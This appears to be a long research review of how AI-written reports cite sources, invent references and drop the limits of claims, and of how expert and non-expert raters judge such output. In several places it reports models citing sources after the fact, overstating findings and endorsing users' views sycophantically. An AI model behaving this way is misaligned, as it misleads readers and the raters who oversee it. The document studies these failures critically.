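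The paper's abstract presents this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is too strong. The figure is how often one model cited a document containing the added phrase, not how many of its ordinary citations were unfaithful, and the model might have cited a relevant document without the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to the method and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three agents that other developers had trained by rewarding correct answers. These agents post-rationalised about as often as the model they were built from, and one did so slightly more often.

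People often write down things they know and look up a reference later, but a model that settles on an answer first and then looks for a matching source may well find one even when most of the evidence points the other way. So how a citation was found can matter even to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors who use these models copy some of the invented references into their papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references match no known title because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the excess over the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three large collections and 1.9% in SSRN, a repository for social science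 and law. The team estimates that 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025.

A separate audit in The Lancet found far fewer fabricated references. It confirmed 4,046 among 97.1 million, in papers dating from January 2023 to February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that number for a single month in PubMed Central, the archive that The Lancet team also used. The methods probably explain much of the gap. The Lancet team started from references with an identifier and confirmed each suspect individually, so it would have missed fabricated references without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is a statistical excess, so it also includes the effect of anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022.

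İlter's correction of his own result shows how wrong a detector can be. In January 2026 he reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Extracting the references from PDF files had garbled many of them. When he checked the papers' source files, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, none of which he had originally flagged.

The rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but there is little doubt that it has risen. The Lancet audit found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.6% of papers at eight AI and security conferences in 2025, up from an average of 0.9% over the previous five years. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports invented references in 2.3% of the papers at one computing education conference in 2026, even though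 most of the references that first looked suspicious turned out to be ordinary mistakes.

Specialists had reviewed many of these papers. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints with unmatched references through to publication in biomedical journals, and 85% of the invented references were still there. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 30 reviewers, 77% said they don't check references thoroughly.

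### Do people read what they cite?

Human authors also cite papers they haven't read. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of citations from other papers without reading the original. The estimate is based on repeated misprints. If dozens of papers give the same wrong page number for a source, most of their authors presumably copied it from one another.

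An author who copies a reference from someone else's bibliography may still have read the paper closely. In the survey, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, which would spread misprints whether or not they had read the papers. People who repeat a misprint may also be more careless than the average author. However, 13 of 75 authors said that they cite papers suggested by AI tools without reading them. The survey was small, and because it relied on people admitting to bad practice, the true share could well be higher.

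Citing unread papers is not new. But a person who copies a reference from another paper usually gets one that exists, and often one that an earlier author had a reason to cite. When a model writes a reference from memory, the paper may not exist or may be irrelevant.

### What the rater sees

A well-formed reference looks like a sign of careful work, and ordinary users reward it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two answers from models with web search. They used a language model to label the citations in about 800 of the conversations, then added the counts to the Bradley–Terry formula to see which kinds went with winning. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal, one more unit of either kind, on the study's normalised scale, goes with a rise in the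 chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways, but there is little sign that the voters could tell a relevant citation from an irrelevant one.

The appearance of a reference does little to show whether it is real. The fabricated references in the Lancet audit were specific to the topic, correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers. In one paper on urinary surgery, the auditors could check 30 references and found that 60% of them were invented and attributed to real urologists.

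Opening the sources does help, but a rater has to open a lot of them. Suppose an answer has 40 citations, of which 4 are bad, and the rater checks 6 at random. The chance that all six are good is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 × 31/35 ≈ 0.51

so the rater finds at least one bad citation with a probability of about 49%. On average they find 0.6 of the four. A rater who opens none finds none, however well they write or reason. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the rater would have to check 21 citations. At two minutes each, that is 42 minutes for a single answer, while WebGPT's raters spent about ten minutes on a whole comparison.

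Careful people without specialist knowledge could do much of the work of checking a citation. Tamas and Kamminga (2026), in *Adding a simple log to in-text citations to strengthen information literacy*, divide this work into four steps. The reader confirms that the source exists and obtains it, looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the claim, judges whether the source's own evidence justifies that passage, and decides whether the finding applies in the new context. They asked 120 master's students in environmental sciences, working in 32 groups, to list each claim in their reports beside the passage that supported it, and every group did. But the students had chosen the sources themselves, and Tamas and Kamminga didn't measure how often the passages supported the claims.

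A reader with time and access can find the source and the passage, at least when the passage is plainly worded. Anyone who follows the link in Jeong's vaccine example will see a study about eyes, although a program that only tests whether links work would pass the citation. Judging how good the evidence is and whether it applies elsewhere depends much more on knowing the subject.

A reader who knows the subject can also reject some citations without opening the source, because they know the paper and know it couldn't contain the claim. One survey in İlter's sample cites Self-Refine, a method from 2023, with the correct identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. The identifier leads to the real paper, so following it seems to confirm the reference. A researcher who knows the method could notice the wrong names at once. A patient outsider could also catch the error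 by comparing the two author lists, but İlter's automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references.

Familiarity can also mislead experts. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name real scientists, those scientists have on average 69% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references. An expert may accept a plausible title with a prominent name on it, much as people asked how many animals Moses took on the ark may not notice that it should be Noah.

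Perhaps an expert's most useful advantage is a better idea of where to look. Suppose a specialist reads the same 40 citations and finds 12 of them slightly odd, including all 4 bad ones. Checking 6 of those 12 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one bad citation, while the outsider has a 49% chance with the same amount of work. If the bad citations all look normal to the specialist, six checks among the odd ones will find nothing.

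## How does a claim lose its boundary conditions without looking wrong?

In the beetroot example, the model wrote that beetroot juice lowers blood pressure, although in one version its source showed this only for a few hours in fifteen healthy men. "For a few hours" and "in healthy men" are boundary conditions, the limits within which a claim holds.

When people shorten a text, they tend to cut boundary conditions first. A sentence needs its subject, verb and result, but it can lose a phrase like "in healthy men" and still be grammatical. The shorter version is easier to read and sounds more confident, and it is often close enough to the truth that a reader has no reason to question it.

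### A pendulum formula without its limit

The standard formula for a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing out and back, is

T = 2π √(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). By this formula, a one-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds.

The derivation uses a shortcut. Gravity pulls the weight back towards the middle with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical. An equation containing sin θ is hard to solve, so physicists replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. At 10 degrees this makes almost no difference, because θ is 0.175 and sin θ is 0.174. At 60 degrees, θ is 1.05 but sin θ is only 0.87. The real pull is then weaker than the formula assumes, and the pendulum takes longer to come back. The true period is

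T = 2π √(L/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

where θ₀ is the widest angle the pendulum reaches on either side.

| Widest angle | True period of a one-metre pendulum | Excess over the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2.01 s | 0.2% |
| 30° | 2.04 s | 1.7% |
| 60° | 2.15 s | 7.3% |
| 90° | 2.37 s | 18.0% |

A careful physicist would write that, for small swings, a pendulum's period is about 2π√(L/g) regardless of their width. Without "for small swings", the sentence still reads like a textbook fact. But if a clockmaker relied on it and let the pendulum swing 60 degrees to each side, the clock would lose more than an hour and a half a day.

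A reader who checks the units, redoes the arithmetic or looks up the formula will find nothing wrong. To object, they have to remember the derivation or think to ask how wide the swing is.

### What summaries leave out

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often models widen research findings in this way. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes: a finding about a particular group becoming a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result moving into the present tense, and a description becoming a recommendation. They counted a text as generalised if it contained at least one such broad conclusion.

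One abstract reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. This version has the correct drug, disease and age group, but it omits the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26-week duration and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also adds the word "safe", which isn't in the original conclusion.

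Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 summarised them in response to a plain request, 89 of its summaries did. For the three worst models (LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek), the increase ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its excess of generalised conclusions fell from 11 points to 4.

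Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of the 100 articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations, but the figure behind this is an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70), not a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries generalised, their odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or 68%, so the models would generalise a little more than twice as often as the experts. That is still a large difference, but the experts were specialists writing for other specialists. University press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate, might do no better than the models.

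### Do newer models still do it?

These models are old, and one informal check suggests that newer ones do better. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He reports in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the same generalisations did not reliably appear, though he notes that this is only an anecdote.

Larger tests still find the problem in current systems. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* covers seven systems that write research reports. A language model compared each report's main conclusions with the documents it cited and scored them from 1 (faithful) to 5. On one set of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or worse, meaning materially stronger or broader than the evidence, ranged from 27% for Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern is "scope expansion", in which a report turns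 a result from a particular setup into a general rule. For example, one report described image models built on self-attention as much more efficient in general, when the evidence was that some of them had needed less computing power in certain comparisons. The scores are only moderately reliable, since a human annotator agreed with 62% of the language model's flags.

To test how much of this comes from citing unopened pages, the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced that share nearly as much. Missing information is part of the cause, but a model can still leave out a claim's limits when it has the full text.

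Models can even recognise the overstatement afterwards. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions, taken from papers too recent for the models to know. The systems described an earlier paper as nearly answering the question in 43 cases, and an independent check found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When asked separately to compare the paper with the question, the systems rejected 31 of the 34. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but their ordinary answers obscured that judgment more.

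Claims can also lose words such as "may" and "suggests". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the five main models made claims sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. Differences in length did not fully explain this, so compression isn't the only cause. Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases.

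Models differ, though, in whether they strengthen or weaken claims more often. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 strengthened 32% of them and weakened 24%, while GPT-5.4 strengthened 15% and weakened 31%. When explicitly told to preserve certainty, the models made both errors about equally often, but they still changed the certainty of about 40% of the sentences. Another language model judged whether certainty had changed. It matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did, but the humans agreed with one another only weakly.

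The abstracts being summarized may also be stating fewer limits on their claims. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that cautious wording in abstracts on machine learning and language technology fell by 22.8% after researchers began to use language models. This is a correlation, so writing habits may have changed for other reasons. But if abstracts do state fewer limits, faithful summaries of them will too.

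### When is it fair to leave a limit out?

A summary doesn't need to include every condition. Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee treat the wording of an abstract, one of the most cautious parts of a paper, as the standard for everything else. Authors generalise much more freely in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to explain what the results mean. On this view, many of the generalisations counted as errors are appropriate in a summary.

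One fair criticism of the measure is that it counts a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as an overgeneralisation even when decades of other trials support the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader claims were true, and they acknowledge that broad statements can be warranted, and useful for explaining science to the public. Their percentages therefore measure how often models departed from the source, and the share of misleading summaries must be smaller.

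Whether a summary can safely omit a limit depends on what the reader will do with the claim. Somebody building a grandfather clock, whose pendulum swings only a few degrees, loses almost nothing if the summary omits "for small swings", but somebody timing a playground swing could be noticeably wrong. A parent reading about dulaglutide can do without the exact doses, but might care that the trial lasted only six months. Both the writer who simplifies a claim and the evaluator who judges the result need to know which limits readers are likely to exceed.

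### Who reads a broad sentence narrowly?

"Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is what linguists call a generic, a statement about a category that doesn't say how many of its members it covers. This one could apply to some people, most people or everyone. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether laypeople, scientists and models read such sentences in the same way. The 432 human participants rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". One scale ran from 1 (the finding applies only to the people studied) to 5 (it applies to all people).

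Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated the generics an average of 0.32 points lower on this scale and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. Putting a finding in the past tense narrowed psychologists' and biomedical researchers' readings of it more than laypeople's.

An advanced degree alone seemed to make little difference. Experts from outside science, such as humanities scholars, rated the generics about as laypeople did. Peters and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the field matters more than education or general scientific training, but their evidence is weaker for scientific training. Scientists from other fields rated the generics 0.23 points lower than laypeople did. The difference wasn't significant, but the group was too small to show whether its ratings were closer to those of laypeople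 or psychologists.

The participants saw sentences without the studies behind them, and none had to find a missing limit. A low rating may also partly reflect doubts about a particular finding. Still, a reader who thinks "statins reduce the risk" applies to nearly everyone has less reason to ask which patients were in the trial. If this carries over to rating, laypeople will overlook more missing limits than specialists will, and the two models might overlook even more.

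Generics are also hard to disprove. Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that a single exception disproves a claim about "all women", but a generic about women can remain true despite exceptions. A patient whom statins didn't help therefore doesn't make the sentence about statins false. People also accept generics on very little evidence. Clear wording can help a little. Readers in the same study rated headlines with "some" as slightly less generalisable than generic ones, but putting headlines in the past tense made no difference.

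### Correct numbers, claims that are too wide

Boundary conditions can disappear even when a system checks everything else carefully. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) describe a team of 30 AI agents that turns a folder of research results into a finished paper, checking the numbers, references and claims along the way. To see which errors survived, two people audited five papers by hand, two written by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent.

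The auditors checked 618 numbers and found one wrong. Of 82 sentences with citations, one had only partial support from its source, and all 78 references were sound. But of 179 sentences that made claims, five were broader than the tests supported. One paper began by saying that label noise (wrong labels in the training data) lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", a large family of methods, although the study had tested only logistic regression. Another said that a measure "does not improve", which was true on average but not in every setting in the paper's table.

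The study is very small, with five papers based on three tasks, and both people rated only one of them. They disagreed about one further claim, which Nguyen and Bagci left out of the count. The developers also audited their own system. Five sentences can't establish how common overreach is, or whether ScientistCrew does better than a single agent. But they show that a paper can claim too much even when its numbers are correct and its references are real. ScientistCrew's own AI checker had passed sentences of this kind.

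### Why is a missing condition hard to see?

Since a missing condition isn't on the page, the reader has to supply it. To question "linear classifiers", the reader must think of other linear classifiers, suspect that they behave differently, and check whether the study included them. To question the dulaglutide summary, the reader must ask about the dose, the length of the trial, the comparison and the side effects, and know which of these could change the conclusion.

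People don't usually look for missing conditions unprompted. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* summarises broad evidence that people judge by the information in front of them and ignore what is absent. A cue can help, but whoever gives it has to know enough about the subject to recognise that a condition is missing.

Checking a claim against its source doesn't always reveal a missing condition. A reader who checks whether dulaglutide controlled blood sugar in the trial will find that it did. Searching for contradictions is no better, because "it worked for 26 weeks" doesn't contradict "it works". *SciZoom* found that fewer than 0.4% of short summaries contradicted their abstracts, and presents this as a reason to trust the summaries. This suggests that few of them are outright false, but they could still leave out conditions. A reader without specialist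 knowledge has a better chance of noticing an omission if they put the source beside the summary and ask what the source adds to each claim, though this takes much longer.

Even when a layperson compares two answers and sees that only one contains "for small swings," they can't tell from the text whether the claim needs that condition.

### Do non-experts prefer the version without the limit?

No study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would need experts and non-experts to choose between pairs of answers that are identical except that one omits a correct boundary condition. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may favour confident, broadly applicable answers, and that training on their choices may encourage models to overgeneralise, but they did not test this.

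The indirect evidence is mixed. When Peters and colleagues asked people how best to report a finding from a single study, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic, with little difference between laypeople and experts. Participants saw the wordings side by side and were told that the finding came from one study, which may have made them more cautious than they would be when rating a long answer. When the same participants rated conclusions individually, they rated hedged ones as slightly less credible than generics.

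Studies of stated uncertainty don't settle the matter either. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty in science news had no overall effect on readers. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answer and less willing to act on it, though their own answers became more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work that found a penalty in human preference data for expressions of uncertainty.

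A hedge such as "may" expresses the writer's uncertainty, while a boundary condition such as "for small swings" states where the formula applies, and the writer can be completely sure of that. A non-expert might see the extra words as precision or as clutter. If they know of no reason why a wide swing should behave differently, they can reasonably choose the shorter sentence.

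## How far apart are expert and non-expert ratings?

The gap depends heavily on the task. In some comparisons, experts and non-experts agree almost completely about which answer is better, and in others their scores are almost unrelated. Some of the clearest measurements come from machine translation, where researchers were already comparing professionals with crowdworkers before ChatGPT existed.

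### The same translations, scored by two groups

WMT, an annual machine translation contest, ranks systems by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rescore leading entries from the 2020 contest, along with human translations. The professionals marked the errors in each passage. Major errors usually lowered the score by five points and minor errors by one.

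The professionals' ranking was very different from the contest's. One human translation from Chinese into English had come last of nine in the contest, but the professionals put it second of ten, behind only another human translation. However, the contest's crowdworkers had not seen the Chinese. They had compared each English version with an English reference translation, so the two groups differed in the text they worked from as well as in expertise.

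To make a fairer comparison, the team gave crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals the same form, which showed the source text and asked for a score from 0 to 6. These are some of the average scores for Chinese to English, with ranks among all ten translations:

| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
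| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The crowdworkers gave all ten translations nearly the same score. For English to German, their average scores spanned 0.46 points, while the professionals' spanned 1.84. Each passage had three professional ratings and only one crowd rating, but that doesn't explain the crowd's narrower range, because fewer ratings make averages noisier without bringing them closer together. The crowdworkers evidently missed or forgave differences that mattered to the professionals.

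The crowdworkers also undervalued a German translation that linguists had deliberately reworded as freely as possible. They ranked it fifth, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the source.

Raters who know both languages may still miss differences that professional translators notice. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, re-examined Microsoft's claim that its system translated Chinese news as well as people did. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked the translations. On a scale derived from those rankings, the human version scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's among the professionals and 0.38 points higher among the researchers. The researchers' gap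 was not statistically significant. With only five evaluators, the difference between the groups could come from one or two individuals.

### Groups that agree only with themselves

Crowdworkers can agree with each other and still measure something different from what experts measure. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was between 0.01 and 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Yet a single crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

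The choice of summarising system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which is what chance would produce. The news article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, so they may have been reacting partly to the story.

The crowdworkers in this study initially agreed with one another more than the experts did, so a quality check based on agreement would have favoured the crowdworkers, the wrong group for anyone who wanted expert judgments. On a common measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the crowdworkers scored 0.49 and the experts 0.41. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 after they saw one another's scores and rated the summaries again.

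The crowdworkers had no second round, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Narayanan also points out that the comparison shows the two groups aren't interchangeable, but not that either is right. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern on the same four criteria. The crowd's typical rating did not track the experts' on any of them, and on consistency the agreement score was −0.35, worse than chance.

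### What each group notices

Raters' explanations give some idea of why the groups differ. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, and explained each choice. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from the contractors who had rated WebGPT's answers.

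The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the contractors 20 times. One expert, for example, objected to an answer that said blood thinners break up clots, which they can't do. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for experts and 6 times for contractors. The contractors more often based their choice on brevity or specific detail. But ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, so the experts cared about good writing too.

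The two sets of explanations covered different questions and different models. The experts also wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. The counts therefore suggest that experts pay more attention to accuracy, but don't establish how much more.

Tone also affects what raters notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write confidently or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for confident answers than for cautious ones.

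The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues rightly put "expert" in quotation marks when they describe their own annotations. They were language technology researchers checking news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and they knew what the experiment was testing. By this report's definition they were mostly careful non-experts, so the result is better evidence of the value of time and care than of the value of knowing the subject.

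### Medical and emotional advice

Laypeople often trust medical advice that physicians doubt. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

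The laypeople accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers as valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones, and 81% of the answers that doctors wrote. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice.

However, the "low accuracy" group was broad. The physicians were asked whether each answer was accurate and could say yes, maybe or no. Three maybes and a yes were enough to put an answer in that group. The physicians may also have been too harsh. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, knowing who had written each one, and scored the model's answers much lower than the doctors'. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the gap between laypeople and physicians may therefore reflect the physicians' distrust of AI.

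Laypeople can often recognise bad advice. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged chatbot advice about everyday medical problems. For one inaccurate answer about chest pain, 42% disagreed that it was accurate, 27% agreed, and the rest were neutral. For an inaccurate answer about a rash, 58% disagreed and 22% agreed. Most participants also recognised the accurate advice as accurate. Errors about familiar symptoms may be easier for laypeople to spot, and being asked directly about accuracy may have made the participants more suspicious.

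Raters can also prefer the same answers while seeing very different numbers of errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about drug treatment. They preferred the physicians' answers in 99%, 97% and 100% of 70 comparisons, respectively. But the beginner saw factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

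A developer would have collected almost the same preference labels from all three evaluators, because the physicians' answers were so much better. The missed errors would matter more if the two answers were close in quality. The figures can't show how error detection changes with training, because there was apparently only one evaluator at each level and the advanced one flagged fewer errors than the beginner.

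In emotional support, an answer may do harm without containing a false statement that someone could check. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts by people who were venting or looking for advice. The model endorsed the user's explanation of events or moral judgment of other people more often when told to write as a close friend than when told to write as a therapist. It also offered more alternative interpretations as a therapist.

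Two annotators from a counselling programme, working independently, agreed on 30 instances of endorsement in a sample of the answers. Laypeople using a simplified version of the same criteria caught 18 of them by majority vote (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). They rated the friend's and the therapist's answers almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

The laypeople missed these instances even though the form asked them to look for endorsement. But endorsement isn't always a mistake, since the user may be right about what happened. The trained annotators also found endorsement hard to judge, with an agreement score of only 0.40. Counting only the instances they agreed on probably left out the hardest cases.

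### Near-experts and deep experts

Most studies treat raters as either experts or non-experts. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, instead varied how closely the subject matched the rater's own work. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a test in which AI systems answer computer science questions with long, referenced reports. An AI judge scores each report on coverage of the necessary points, relevance of its paragraphs, citation precision and citation recall.

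The researchers recruited five annotators on Upwork, four with a doctorate and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. They worked under three arrangements:

- **Random assignment.** Annotators received questions at random and ranked three reports on each. Two annotators judged every set, which took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 sets of reports gave 600 pairs.
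- **Near-expert assignment.** The four computer scientists each chose five questions within or near their own field. They scored the reports on the four measures before ranking them, which took about 90 minutes a set and gave 60 pairs.
- **Deep-expert assignment.** All five annotators wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the reports in the same detailed way. This gave 75 pairs.

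With random assignment, two annotators gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting cases where one called a tie and the other picked a winner as disagreements. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, which can't be quite right because half credit for every disagreement would only raise the figure to 77.5%. Full credit would fit, and would mean that the annotators picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. Either way, much of the disagreement was about whether two reports differed enough to matter.

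The AI judge's overall scores matched the near-experts' in 66.7% of pairs and the deep experts' in 58.7%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can imitate a general researcher in the field but not someone who knows the exact topic.

This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. Those percentages come from 40 of 60 pairs and 44 of 75. If the pairs were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −8 to +24 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because each set of three reports supplied three pairs and the same few people did all the judging. The questions also differed between the two arrangements, and the researchers had to replace one of the AI systems.

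The gap between near-experts and deep experts also varied across the four separate measures. On citation recall (whether claims had enough support), agreement with the judge fell from 63.3% for near-experts to 53.3% for deep experts. On relevance it rose from 43.3% to 54.7%, and on the other two it hardly changed.

In a follow-up, the annotators reviewed 151 passages where they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance. They saw the judge's reasoning, where available, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the disagreement subjective. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 verdicts as independent even though they came from at most five people.

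Near-experts may defer to a model because it has taught them something, which improves their labels, or because its explanation sounds convincing, which only makes their labels more like the model's. The follow-up can't show which happened, because nobody established which passages were actually relevant. Both groups kept their original verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, so even the deep experts seldom insisted that the judge was wrong.

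### Where non-experts do well

For simple tasks, a few non-experts can replace an expert. *Cheap and Fast* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared labels from experts and Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers on five kinds of language task, such as recognising the emotion in a text, judging how similar two words are, and putting events in order. The crowdworkers' labels agreed closely with the experts' on all five.

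These tasks rely mainly on knowledge that any fluent English speaker has. In that sense the crowdworkers were experts too, so the result doesn't conflict with the findings on translation or medicine.

Crowdworkers do less well when they have to apply a researcher's categories. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels for texts from 14 published papers. Crowdworkers' average agreement with the papers' own human coders was 0.20, while AI models' was 0.33. Both figures are low, so crowdworkers' lack of training can't be the only difficulty.

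Overall preferences can also be good enough to rank whole systems, even when they are unreliable for individual answers. Suppose a rater picks the better system's answer only 60% of the time and makes mistakes at random. Over 200 comparisons, the better system has a more than 99% chance of winning the majority.

Hwang and colleagues found a milder version of this. They measured how well the AI judge's ordering matched the annotators' preferences, again on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 for the ranking of six systems. For pairs on which the annotators agreed, the scores rose to 0.36 and 0.60. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the 0.60 to 1.00. But the researchers excluded Elicit after noticing that the judge and the annotators disagreed about it, and the remaining five systems form only ten pairs.

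Averaging ratings reduces only random mistakes, so it can't correct for a quality that a whole group of raters fails to notice. The crowdworkers in Freitag and colleagues' study scored many passages but still ranked a good human translation seventh, apparently because they shared the same preferences. More ratings from similar raters would only have made that ranking look more certain.

Agreement between raters also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. When Hwang and colleagues compared a strong system with a weak one, the annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the two strongest systems. A study that compares obviously good answers with obviously bad ones can therefore make any group of raters look reliable.

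### How reliable are the experts?

Experts often disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 58% of the time on average. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators rate Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest rater gave nearly 80% more error points than the most lenient, although all had similar workloads covering the same ten translations.

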